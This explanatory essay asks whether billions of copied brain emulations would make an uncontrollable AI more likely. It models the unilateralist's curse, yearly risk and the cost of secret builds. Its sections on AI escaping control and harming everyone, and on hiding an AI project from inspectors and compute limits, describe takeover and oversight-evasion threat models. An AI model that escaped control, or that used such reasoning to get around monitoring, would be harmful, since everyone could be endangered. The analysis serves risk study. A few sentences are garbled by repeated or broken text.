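# Would billions of copyable emulated minds make an unsafe AI more likely?

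## What are emulated minds, and why might they build dangerous AI?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run software that processes signals as that brain did. The result, called an emulation, would think and act as the person would. The scanned person is called the original. Nobody has come close to building an emulation of a human.

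Emulated minds matter to AI safety because they would be software, which is easy to copy. Some writers expect that a society with emulations would soon have billions of them, many of them capable researchers. If one such mind, or a small team, could build a new and dangerous kind of AI without anyone's permission, then a larger number of minds might increase the danger.

### How a brain would become a file

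*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record neurons at work in a living brain, using either implanted electrodes or microscopes that detect fluorescent signs of activity. Second, to map the wiring, they chemically fix the brain after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image every section. Software traces each neuron through the images, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. Third, researchers model each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable values, such as the strength of a given connection, and tune those values until the network's activity matches the recordings. A simulated or robotic body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements. Scanning destroys the brain, so with anything like present methods the original would be dead before the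 emulation first ran.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs by whatever means. In their example of a simulation, a language model trained on somebody's diary may write just like the diarist. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters because the worry about copied AI researchers requires copies that can do new research, and imitating a researcher well isn't enough for that.

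*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), gives the fullest account of life after that point ("em" is his word for an emulation). Anyone with access to the file and blank hardware can start another emulation with exactly the same memories and habits, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. All the emulations that descend from one original make up a copy clan. A clan has no natural size limit, and all its members remember the same childhood.

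Emulations can also be saved and restarted. Hanson estimates that they could afford to store a snapshot of themselves at least every five minutes of their own experienced time. Someone could later start identical copies from whichever snapshot they choose. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagined a worker who saves a copy at a moment of peak productivity and reboots from it whenever the mood passes. She added that a "Big Brother" could do the same to keep people's goals fixed.

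Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most work. An emulation would split off a spur at the start of the working day, and by the end of the day the spur would have stopped for good or retired. Many of these tasks would take about an hour. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur would have learned from the job would be lost. Hanson thinks emulations would see a spur's end less as a death than as an episode they chose not to remember.

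Emulations could also think faster than humans, because their speed depends on hardware rather than brain cells. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. At a thousand times human speed, which he treats as typical, an emulation does a year of thinking in just under nine hours.

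### Why there might be billions of them

Suppose an emulated programmer earns ten times the rent of the hardware that runs her. Anyone with spare hardware can profit by running more copies of her, without paying to raise or train them. Each copy adds to the supply of programmers, which lowers the wage. Copying stays profitable until the wage has fallen close to the cost of the hardware.

Hanson expects that by the time about 1,000 humans have become emulations that compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He calls such wages "Malthusian", after the economist who argued that population grows until most people live near subsistence. Emulations at subsistence would earn barely enough to cover their own running costs, but they needn't be hungry or in pain.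 Reluctance to be copied would do little to stop wages from falling, because copies of those who don't mind would fill the jobs.

A large population of emulations would come from rapid growth, not from low wages alone. Factories could make emulated workers as fast as they make other capital, so Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks. If the population doubled every three weeks, for example, it would grow from a thousand to a billion in twenty doublings, or a little over a year. His scenario has many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions. Most of the wages in it go to the thousand most productive clans, so an average large clan would have millions of members.

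The prospect of billions of emulations depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that nobody stops the copying. Hanson generally assumes competitive markets and light regulation. He grants that strong global coordination could hold the numbers down, but thinks the surveillance it needs would be hard to manage. The second assumption is that hardware will be cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong drafted with help from an AI model, estimates that one emulation at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of the graphics processors used for AI, mostly because storing the state of its synapses takes so much memory. At the memo's central figure of 20,000, the world's entire stock of these processors forecast for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. A billion would need 500,000 times that stock. At an assumed price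 of one dollar per processor per hour, each emulation would also cost $20,000 an hour to run, and few jobs would pay that much.

So the economic argument describes a later stage, after the cost per emulation has dropped enormously. It could drop a long way. The memo's author expects that modellers could prune synapses and reduce the memory needed, but cannot say by how much. Salamon described a different way for large numbers to appear suddenly, in which hardware accumulates for years before the software exists, and billions of copies are running soon after the software arrives. She was talking about AI in general. For emulations, this could happen only if hardware is not the last requirement to be met, and on current estimates it may well be the last.

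### Why emulations might still build designed AI

Salamon thinks even a world with billions of cheap digital workers would develop another kind of artificial mind. She calls emulation "not a stable state", mainly because if human researchers can design an AI, simulated human researchers can design it faster. The process ends either with a designed AI, meaning a mind that people have engineered or trained rather than copied from a brain, or with some lasting halt to research.

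Anyone who wants a mind well beyond the human range would also have a reason to design one from scratch, because emulations may be hard to improve. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an emulation usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part breaks another. She does expect people to try variations, and one that worked could spread across the hardware at once, but heavy editing might soon produce something inhuman. Hanson guesses from the pattern of past eras that the era of emulations would last only a year or two by the calendar. Minds running a thousand times faster than ours would experience that as a thousand years or more in which to do AI research.

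Salamon listed four outcomes the world could settle into: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, and human extinction. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid climb in ability as AI systems improve their own design.) She drew up the list for today's world, which has no emulations and which she also considers unstable. She treated emulation as a stage on the way to one of the four outcomes and asked whether going through it improves the odds.

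She thought it probably did. Her best argument concerns lead time. By her count, the United States built the nuclear bomb four years before the next country. If a project with a similar lead had emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, they would do four thousand years of safety work in those four years. Emulations are also more or less people, so we understand them fairly well, and society could prepare institutions for them in advance. And a project could test the same person repeatedly from the same saved state before trusting them with anything delicate.

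These are good points about a single careful project that stays ahead, but they apply poorly to a world in which billions of emulations work for rival employers. In that world, anyone with fast hardware could gain a lead in calendar time, and far more people would have to be patient. Salamon saw some of this herself, worrying that one clan might take over by economic means or by hacking, and use its position to invent a powerful AI.

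*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to present a more pessimistic view. Emulations may be less intelligent than other forms of AI, so people may go on to develop those other forms. Humanity would then face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to designed AI, and the total risk could be higher than if designed AI had come first. But the second transition might go better if emulations were there to manage it. Neither side has measurements to support its view, and they disagree largely about whether the extra minds would mostly make AI development more cautious or mostly increase the number of attempts to build it.

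### Why one unsafe build could be enough

An unsafe build means creating a designed AI that its makers cannot control and that could irreversibly harm everyone. A builder is any person, team or clan that can carry out a build without others' consent.

Salamon argues that a single build could do so much harm because a mind with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and a more capable mind can rearrange it more deeply. Our ancestors chipped stone tools, for example, while we make laptops. Most changes as large as a very powerful AI could make would kill us, she argues, since we depend on the present arrangement of things. Values already differ starkly between animal species, and the range of possible values is much wider than that. Few of those values would leave room for humans, so she compares building an AI that has them to threading a needle. The AI could also copy itself across whatever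 hardware it reached and perhaps improve its own design.

This argument is a sketch from a short talk, and someone could reasonably dispute it at several points. The most interesting objection is that emulations would be harder to overwhelm than we are. Salamon makes part of this case, noting that an emulation speeds up whenever its hardware does, so computers would never seem faster to it, and it could keep better track of the AI programs it was experimenting with. Billions of such minds would be a strong defence. But a designed AI could run on the same fast hardware without being tied to the layout of a human brain. The argument also still holds if many escape attempts fail. It needs only some chance that one AI escapes, because harm of this kind leaves nobody in a position to try again.

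The number of emulations able to build a dangerous AI matters because one can go ahead even if a thousand others decide against it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which many well-meaning agents can each act alone, so the most optimistic one decides for all of them. The risk might be lower if emulations formed what Shulman calls a "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

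### How far the technology has come

In 2026 brain emulation has reached the level of insects at most. In September Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, and they wrote that modelling it remains out of reach. After enthusiasts had the fly map "playing" video games, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, pointed out that nobody has uploaded a fly. Lifelike movement proves little, as Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They used a trained network to connect a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body, and the result walked well despite being biologically meaningless. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, with error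 bars of a further 20 to 50 years. He expects it to be a generic brain pieced together from many donors, without any particular person's memories. Most current brain models also can't learn over hours or days, and an emulation would need to do that to carry out AI research.

Designed AI is well ahead of brain emulation. The LessWrong memo predicts that designed AI will reach general human-level ability within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, before anyone has scanned a whole human brain. Hanson's scenario requires emulations to come first. He assumed in 2016 that designed AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, which looks much less likely now.

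The question about billions of copies therefore assumes that emulations become numerous while someone could still build an unsafe AI. That could happen if designed AI stalled for decades or, in a scenario Salamon mentioned, if a partly controlled AI helped to create emulations that then built something more sophisticated. According to the memo, even a superintelligent AI would need about a year to produce the first emulation. If by then an AI had escaped control, or one power policed all AI research, the number of emulations would make little difference to the risk.

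## Why does a larger population make an unsafe build more likely?

A larger population includes more potential builders of an unsafe AI. A builder might honestly mistake a dangerous design for a safe and useful one, or might go ahead out of malice, greed or recklessness despite the danger to everyone else. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that when many actors each have some independent chance of doing something alone, the chance that at least one does it approaches one as their number grows. A tiny chance per builder can therefore become near certainty across a billion builders. Bostrom distinguishes the two cases, calling this the unilateralist's curse only when the actors share the same goals.

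### Honest mistakes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group can easily end up doing something most of its members would have avoided, even if nobody in it means any harm. They give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859. Plenty of other people could have done the same and hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would be nice to hunt, but they multiplied and soon became the country's most hated pest.

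The model has N agents, each able to carry out some act alone. Every agent wants to act only if the act would be good for everyone overall. The act's true value, V*, is negative if the act is harmful and doesn't depend on who does it. No agent knows V*, so each has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. In the worked examples, the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so one unit of value is the typical size of an error.

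Let p be the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful act to be good. An agent avoids this mistake with probability 1 − p, and all N agents avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance P that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When V* is −1, p is about 16%, so each agent correctly decides not to act roughly five times in six. The chance that at least one agent acts is 29% with two agents, 50% with four, and 97% with twenty.

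Better judgement helps, but larger numbers soon cancel the improvement. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigners for the interests of AI systems, imagines *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*

 playing out among ten organisations that each judge correctly nine times in ten. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake is only about 35%. If outside criticism and internal checks cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance rises to 74%. But with a hundred organisations at the same 3%, it would fall below 5%.

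Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that the average view of many independent and fairly reliable judges gets closer to the truth as their number grows. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the highest estimate in the group gets further from the truth at the same time. The "winner's curse" in auctions is a similar problem, where the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and overpays. A billion emulations might judge an AI design very well by voting on it, but the vote doesn't help if any one of them can build it anyway.

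The unilateralist's curse is a reason to worry about harmful acts. When an act is good, a large population is harmless and even useful, because a beneficial AI needs only one builder who recognises its value, and a billion judges would hardly ever all miss it.

### A billion judges

Bostrom and colleagues consider only small groups, but their formula also applies to a billion judges. If errors are independent and normally distributed, as they assume, and an unsafe build has a true value six standard deviations below zero, the chance that any one judge thinks it good is about one in a billion. On average one judge in the billion makes this mistake, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. At five standard deviations, about 290 judges make it, so somebody is practically certain to build. At seven, the chance that at least one judge makes it is about 0.1%.

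The chance that someone acts therefore falls from near certainty to near zero over a narrow range of values for the act. That range also moves slowly as the population grows. A group of a thousand has one mistaken judge on average when the act's value is 3.1 standard deviations below zero. For a group of a million the figure is 4.8, and for a billion it is 6. Going from a thousand judges to a billion only roughly doubles how obviously bad the act has to be, so on these assumptions a billion judges are much less alarming than they sound.

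An unsafe build could kill everyone and still be less than six standard deviations below zero on this scale, because the unit is the size of the judges' errors, and those could be enormous too. People who disagree about whether an AI would kill everyone disagree about its value by a huge amount. The share of informed judges who get it wrong is a better guide to where the build falls than the size of the harm. If one in six does, the build is one standard deviation below zero. If one in a thousand does, it is 3.1 below, and a billion judges would include a million in favour of building. For the build to be six below, only one informed judge in a billion could get it wrong. It is hard to think of any contested technical question with that much agreement.

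The calculation also depends heavily on how common very large errors are, and a normal distribution makes them extremely rare. Two other distributions have the same average and standard deviation but fatter tails, so extreme errors are more common. In a double-exponential distribution, each further standard deviation from the average divides the chance of a mistake by about four. In the power-law distribution used here (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the distance from the average. The table gives the average number of judges, out of a billion, who would wrongly think the act good.

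| True value of the act | Normal errors | Double-exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 290 | 425,000 | 1.6 million |
| −6 | 1 | 103,000 | 950,000 |
| −7 | 0.001 | 25,000 | 600,000 |

For an average of only one judge to be mistaken, the act's value would have to be about 14 standard deviations below zero if errors are double-exponential, and about 600 if they follow a power law. The reassuring result at seven standard deviations does not hold in either case.

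Fat tails seem more realistic for judgements about new technology, because the largest errors tend to come from something the judge hasn't thought of. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which Bostrom describes, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction, but the other did too. If the range covered two standard deviations either side of the prediction, the yield was nine standard deviations too high, which should happen about once in nine billion billion tests if errors are normally distributed. Even if the range covered only one standard deviation either side, it should happen about once in 300,000. One case can't establish how errors are distributed in general, but an AI developer could overlook a mechanism in much the same way.

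Does a large enough population always produce a mistake? Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper, prove that the chance climbs towards one as N grows unless errors have an upper limit and the act is worse than that limit. If no judge could ever be that wrong, extra judges would add nothing to the risk. Perhaps competence sets some such limit, since a mind that knows how to build an advanced AI probably knows something about the dangers. I wouldn't expect

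 it to escape, such a builder might still say, and be wrong for a reason that no expert had yet considered.

In the model, every agent's errors average out to zero. If builders lean towards optimism, even a single builder may be likely to go wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this bias as an extra danger unrelated to the curse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that people tend to overrate their own ideas, and builders would be judging their own designs. With normal errors, a shared optimism of one standard deviation would turn the case at six standard deviations into the case at five, raising the average number of mistaken judges from one to 290. Shared pessimism would lower the risk, but the risk would still grow with the population.

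### Malice, greed and recklessness

Some builders might not be trying to benefit everyone. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. A large enough population would therefore probably include some people in the residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and that no punishment would deter them. This estimate is a guess and isn't based on a survey. If it held for emulations, a billion builders would include over a thousand such people.

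Of Bostrom's scenarios, "moderately easy bio-doom" is the closest to an unsafe build. In it, five semi-skilled people working for a year can make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in such a world. He points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them.

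Many more people would want to build a powerful AI than a doomsday pathogen, because a machine that could do the work of a thousand experts might make its builder rich. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that only someone with very unusual values would misuse from those that give ordinary people or governments a reason to take dangerous risks. He puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the second group, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching before the AI is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. Emulations who earn barely enough to cover their own hardware would have an obvious reason to take such a risk. Even if no builder wanted to destroy anything, the share willing to take the risk could then be far higher than one in a million.

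Greedy builders can also be mistaken about what benefits them. Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested agents can harm others either because what benefits them is bad for everyone else, or because they overestimate their own gains. A builder who loses control of an AI has probably overestimated their gains, since an AI that harms everyone harms its builder too.

### Risk that accumulates over time

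The model of honest mistakes covers a single decision. Motives can change, so it makes more sense to treat malice and recklessness as a yearly risk. Let q be the chance that a given builder carries out an unsafe build in a given year. A population of N builders then produces Nq unsafe builds a year on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−Nq)

This is almost the same as the earlier formula, because (1 − q)^N is very close to exp(−Nq) when q is small.

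Suppose q is one in 100 million. Nobody has measured it, and this value only illustrates the formula. With a million builders, the chance of an unsafe build is about 1% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 69 years. With a billion builders, there are ten unsafe builds a year on average. The chance of at least one in a year is 99.995%, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% in about 25 days. To bring the annual chance back down to 1% with a billion builders, each would have to be a thousand times less likely to make an unsafe build.

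The physician John Sotos uses essentially the same model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technological civilisations survive. He assumes that some number of people or groups each control a means of ending civilisation, that each has the same yearly chance of using it, and that the first use is fatal. In the notation above, the median survival time is about 0.7/(Nq) years. Sotos was mainly worried about engineered diseases, but he says machine intelligences could count towards N if they had the necessary technology.

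To estimate how many people might soon be able to end civilisation, Sotos searched a medical research database for papers on genetic techniques published over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If only 10,000 people gained the ability, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in about ten years. With a million people, keeping the risk that low would require a yearly chance per person below one in a billion, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". At exactly one in a billion, the median survival time would be 700 years with a million people and about eight months with a billion.

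Emulations complicate these sums because they could multiply and think quickly. In the earlier example, the population doubles every three weeks, so it would grow from a thousand builders to a billion in about 60 weeks. At q of one in 100 million, the chance of an unsafe build by then is a little over half. About half of the total exposure falls in the last three weeks, so a society that got through the first year unharmed would have learned very little about the danger ahead.

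Speed matters if q depends on how much time a builder experiences. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand times as many chances each year to become bitter, desperate or careless. A million such minds would then pose the same yearly risk as a billion at human speed.

### When nobody knows the rate

The largest uncertainty is q, which could be wrong by many factors of ten. Bostrom uses this kind of uncertainty to argue that improving people's character would do surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the number of destructive people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk from technologies that empower individuals by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that the number of such people it would take to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several factors of ten, so halving the residual makes a difference only if the true number falls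 within a narrow part of that range.

The same reasoning can be applied to emulations

 by putting the uncertainty into q. Suppose q lies somewhere between one in a million and one in a trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Averaged over that range, the yearly chance of an unsafe build is about 6% with a million builders and 54% with a billion. Halving the billion lowers the chance only to 49%. So modest changes in the population hardly matter, but a thousandfold increase matters a great deal, even to someone with no idea what the true rate is.

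The average also shows why 99.995% is too confident, since that figure assumes q is exactly one in 100 million. If q were one in a trillion, which nothing we know about emulations rules out, a billion builders would create a risk of only 0.1% a year.

A few reckless builders can also account for nearly all the danger, even when the average rate is low. Sotos points out that if one person is certain to end civilisation within a year, it will end however careful everybody else is. When individual chances are small, the total risk depends on their sum, so a population with a few reckless members can be as dangerous as a much larger one in which everybody is slightly careless.

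### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat all N builders as equally able to act. Sotos counts only those with everything they need to make a weapon and deliver it. The basic designs of nuclear weapons are fairly well known, yet he estimates that only about two people could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A billion emulations might also include far fewer than a billion builders. Needing even one partner could lower the risk further. If a build took two mistaken judges instead of one, the 63% chance at six standard deviations would fall to 26%, and the two would still have to find each other. At five standard deviations there would be 290 mistaken judges, so needing two would barely change the chance that enough of them existed.

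The formulas also assume that builders decide independently. Copies of one person might all make the same mistake or all avoid it, in which case a billion copies wouldn't count as a billion independent judges.

Finally, nobody in either model responds to anybody else. In reality, a failed attempt might frighten other builders into stopping. Defences could also improve, which in Sotos's model would reduce the number of people able to do fatal harm. His model ignores near misses and assumes that the first use always succeeds. Cooper's earlier model of bioterrorism, which Sotos set out to generalise, shows how much this can matter. It has ten billion people, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That means a thousand attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasts for 8,000 years on average, probably because each attack also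 reduces the number of potential attackers, until so few people are left that attacks become rare. An AI that escaped control and harmed everyone would leave no such survivors.

Builders' reactions to each other can also make the danger worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers of highly capable AI. If a developer believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it wants to deploy. The most worried developers can therefore have the strongest incentive to race, even if their own safety work is inadequate. This problem differs from the unilateralist's curse, which the paper claims to formalize, because agents in the original model of the curse don't react to what they expect others to do. In a society of a billion builders, the two problems could reinforce each other. A cautious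 builder who knew how many others could build an unsafe AI would expect one of them to do so soon, and might decide to build one first.

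## Could one emulated mind build such an AI cheaply and in secret?

A billion emulations raise the risk only through those able to build a dangerous AI. If one in a thousand can, there are a million potential builders. Lowering that share to one in a million leaves a thousand, and on average a thousandth as many unsafe AIs built. The share therefore matters as much as the population size, and it is harder to guess. A builder needs skill, labour, hardware and time, and probably has to hide the work from anyone who would stop it.

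### Skill, labour and time

Copying could make expertise in AI research far more common than it is among humans today. If ten of the thousand clans that dominate Hanson's scenario specialised in it, and all the clans were the same size, about 1% of emulations, or ten million out of a billion, would have the relevant skills.

A large AI project needs people who understand chips, data, training methods and the software that makes thousands of processors work together. Copies of one expert would all start with the same gaps in their knowledge, but each could study a different speciality. At a thousand times human speed, a hundred copies started on Monday morning could each have studied for four years by Tuesday evening.

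An emulation could staff a private laboratory with copies of itself, whereas human conspirators have to recruit strangers, any of whom might talk. Salamon expects digital minds to have fewer coordination problems when many are copies of a single mind. Copies might still quarrel with the organiser or refuse to help, but the organiser would know them well.

Suppose building such an AI takes 2,000 person-years of research, the work of a thousand people for two years. A hundred copies running at a thousand times human speed could do that much thinking in just over a week. An inspector who visited every month could find nothing suspicious on one visit and a finished AI on the next.

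Building such an AI also takes experiments, though. AI companies spend a lot of computing on them before they commit to a long training run, according to Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to take nearly three years. The copies could pause themselves until the results came in, but that wouldn't make the computers finish any sooner. How quickly the copies could build the AI, and how easily they could hide the project, therefore depends mainly on the hardware.

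### Comparing a life with a training run

Every emulation occupies a large computer that could do other work. The computer's size depends on how much of the brain's detail the software has to reproduce. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 scenarios for when emulation might arrive, using 2008 estimates of the computing needed at each level of detail. A network of simplified neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second. Adding the electrical state of each part of each neuron raises the figure to 10^22, and adding the chemistry inside the cells raises it to 10^25. Nobody knows which level is necessary, but Sandberg centred his guesses near the electrical one.

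The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Dividing that number by the speed of the emulation's hardware gives the time the hardware would need to do the same run.

| What the emulation reproduces | Operations a second | Time to do the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified neurons | 10^18 | 16 years |
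| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 14 hours |
| Chemistry inside the cells | 10^25 | 50 seconds |

The Grok 4 training run is only a rough comparison, because an AI that could harm everyone might take much more computing to build. Companies publish little about their newest models, but unofficial guesses put the largest training runs of 2026 at two or three times the size of Grok 4's. Experiments before the final run would add to the total.

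Sixteen years is probably an overestimate, even if simplified neurons are enough. The LessWrong memo's figure of 20,000 processors per emulation refers to the H100, a common AI chip. Each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second of the kind used in AI training, and training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. So the 20,000 processors could do the Grok 4 run in about two years. The circuits that make H100s so good at training are of little use for simulating a brain, so they would be mostly idle while the emulation ran.

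The 14-hour figure is also misleading because it makes the training run look small, when in fact the emulation needs an enormous amount of computing. At 10^22 operations a second, one emulation would need the full power of ten million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A billion emulations could exist only in a world with several hundred million times that much computing, where a run the size of Grok 4's would be a trivial expense.

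A finished AI might also need much less hardware than the emulation that built it. In a report for the funder Coefficient Giving, Joe Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match the brain's performance at tasks without copying its mechanisms. His central figure is 10^15 operations a second, a thousandth of the lowest figure for an emulation. If that is right, the hardware for one emulation could run a thousand designed minds of human ability, and anyone who measured only the amount of computing couldn't tell them from a single emulation.

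### Why a limit on computing might catch ordinary lives

A limit on the size of training runs looks practical today because so few projects are large. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Inspectors could plausibly look into 200 projects.

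In a society of emulations, everyone would pass the same threshold just by living. An emulation running at 10^18 operations a second uses 10^26 operations in about three years of experienced time. At 10^22, it takes less than three hours. No limit on total operations could therefore catch someone building an unsafe AI without also catching a billion law-abiding residents. Limiting each emulation's hardware wouldn't solve the problem either, since the hardware needed to run one emulation may be enough for a patient builder, and a clan could pool its allowances. Regulators would have to inspect each computer to find out what it was doing.

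Better methods would make this harder. Epoch AI's 2026 figures show that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures don't cover the cost of training, and the fall is partly due to cheaper chips. If we assume, more cautiously, that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls threefold each year, then after ten years a model as capable as Grok 4 would take about 8.5×10^21 operations to train. Hardware running at 10^18 operations a second could do that in under two and a half hours.

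Engineers would presumably also find ways to run emulations on less hardware, which would slow the change in the ratio. But there is a limit to how much they can simplify an emulation, because it has to keep behaving like a particular person, a constraint that a designed AI doesn't have.

Steady progress also means nobody would start a sixteen-year run. Epoch AI has modelled how long a training run can be before its developer would do better to wait for better hardware and methods. With the same threefold yearly fall, a builder facing a sixteen-year run should wait about two and a half years and then start. The run would then take less than a year, and the whole project about three and a half years. For most of that time the builder would only be waiting, which an inspector could not detect.

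### Who could afford it

These comparisons treat an emulation's hardware as available for other work, but an emulation on subsistence wages has none to spare. It could save itself to storage, use its computer for the training run and have the machine restart it afterwards. It wouldn't notice the gap, but its employer would notice its absence, and it would have no income to pay the rent.

An emulation could save up for a training run faster if brains take more computation to emulate. An emulation that could set aside an amount equal to 1% of its hardware costs would need about 1,600 years of its own time to pay for the Grok 4 training run if emulating a brain takes 10^18 operations a second, or 58 days if it takes 10^22.

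Paying for the research would take far longer. At subsistence wages, 2,000 person-years of work costs the same as running one emulation for 2,000 years, whatever level of detail emulations need. A lone emulation saving 1% of its income would need 200,000 years to pay for it. A clan of a million could raise the money in about ten weeks of experienced time, or under two hours of calendar time if its members ran a thousand times faster than humans. So the builders would mostly be large clans, employers and the rich, perhaps thousands of them rather than a billion. This protection lasts only while the methods are secret. If someone publishes a working method, other builders can skip the research and pay only for the run.

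Most emulations would probably rent their hardware, and the owner could see how much power and memory each one used and how much data it sent. On present hardware, the power use would be conspicuous. The largest AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, so an emulation running on 20,000 H100s at the same efficiency would draw about 31 megawatts. But a training run on the same machines would draw about as much as the emulation had, so the owner would be more likely to notice the emulation's absence from work than a change in power use.

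The owners of emulated minds could also build such an AI, and they would have plenty of chances to do so in secret. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, raises the possibility that digital workers would be much like slaves, even if not literally, and that employers might select them for liking it. Workers with so little freedom would have few chances to start a secret project.

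Short-lived copies lower the share further, because a copy that exists for an hour can't run a project that takes years. If nine in ten emulations were short-lived, the number of potential builders would fall by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the uncertainty about everything else. But short-lived copies could also be very useful to a builder who already had the hardware. Each could work for an hour on a small piece of the project without learning what it was for, and would then no longer exist to report it.

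In 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, computing is the last requirement to be met, and a million dollars initially buys at most one emulation. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, hardware might be much less scarce when emulations first appear. A million dollars might then pay for hundreds of emulations at once, and in some scenarios for billions, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extremes. A person of moderate wealth could then start a private laboratory before wages had fallen or anyone had written rules for it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) make the related argument in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

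### Would "Moore's Law of Mad Science" stop?

Salamon mentions "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Faster computers let less able people do what once took a genius. Salamon argues that the law would no longer hold for emulations, because they would speed up along with their computers, so AI experiments would never seem any faster to them.

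Her argument is somewhat stronger if emulations earn subsistence wages. If pay falls along with the price of hardware, the average emulation can afford only about as much computing as it takes to run one emulation, however cheap processors become.

But the argument works only if computers improve by getting faster, and much of the recent growth in AI computing has come from using more processors at once. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers can spread a training run across the extra processors, but a brain emulation has to calculate each moment before it can begin the next, and its processors have to keep exchanging signals. Sandberg notes that an emulation's speed depends on how far the work of a brain can be divided up. Once an emulation reached that limit, more processors would speed up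 AI training but not the emulation, and the law would apply to emulations just as it does to us.

Better knowledge also makes world-destroying projects easier, even without better computers, because each published method saves the next builder some work. If research by human-speed minds lowered the IQ needed for such a project by one point every 18 months, emulations doing the same research a thousand times faster would lower it by a point every 13 hours. The emulations would experience those hours as 18 months, so to them the rate would seem unchanged.

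Salamon's remaining argument is that emulations could supervise AI experiments better than we can. That would help a builder who wants to be careful, but it wouldn't make it any harder to build the AI carelessly.

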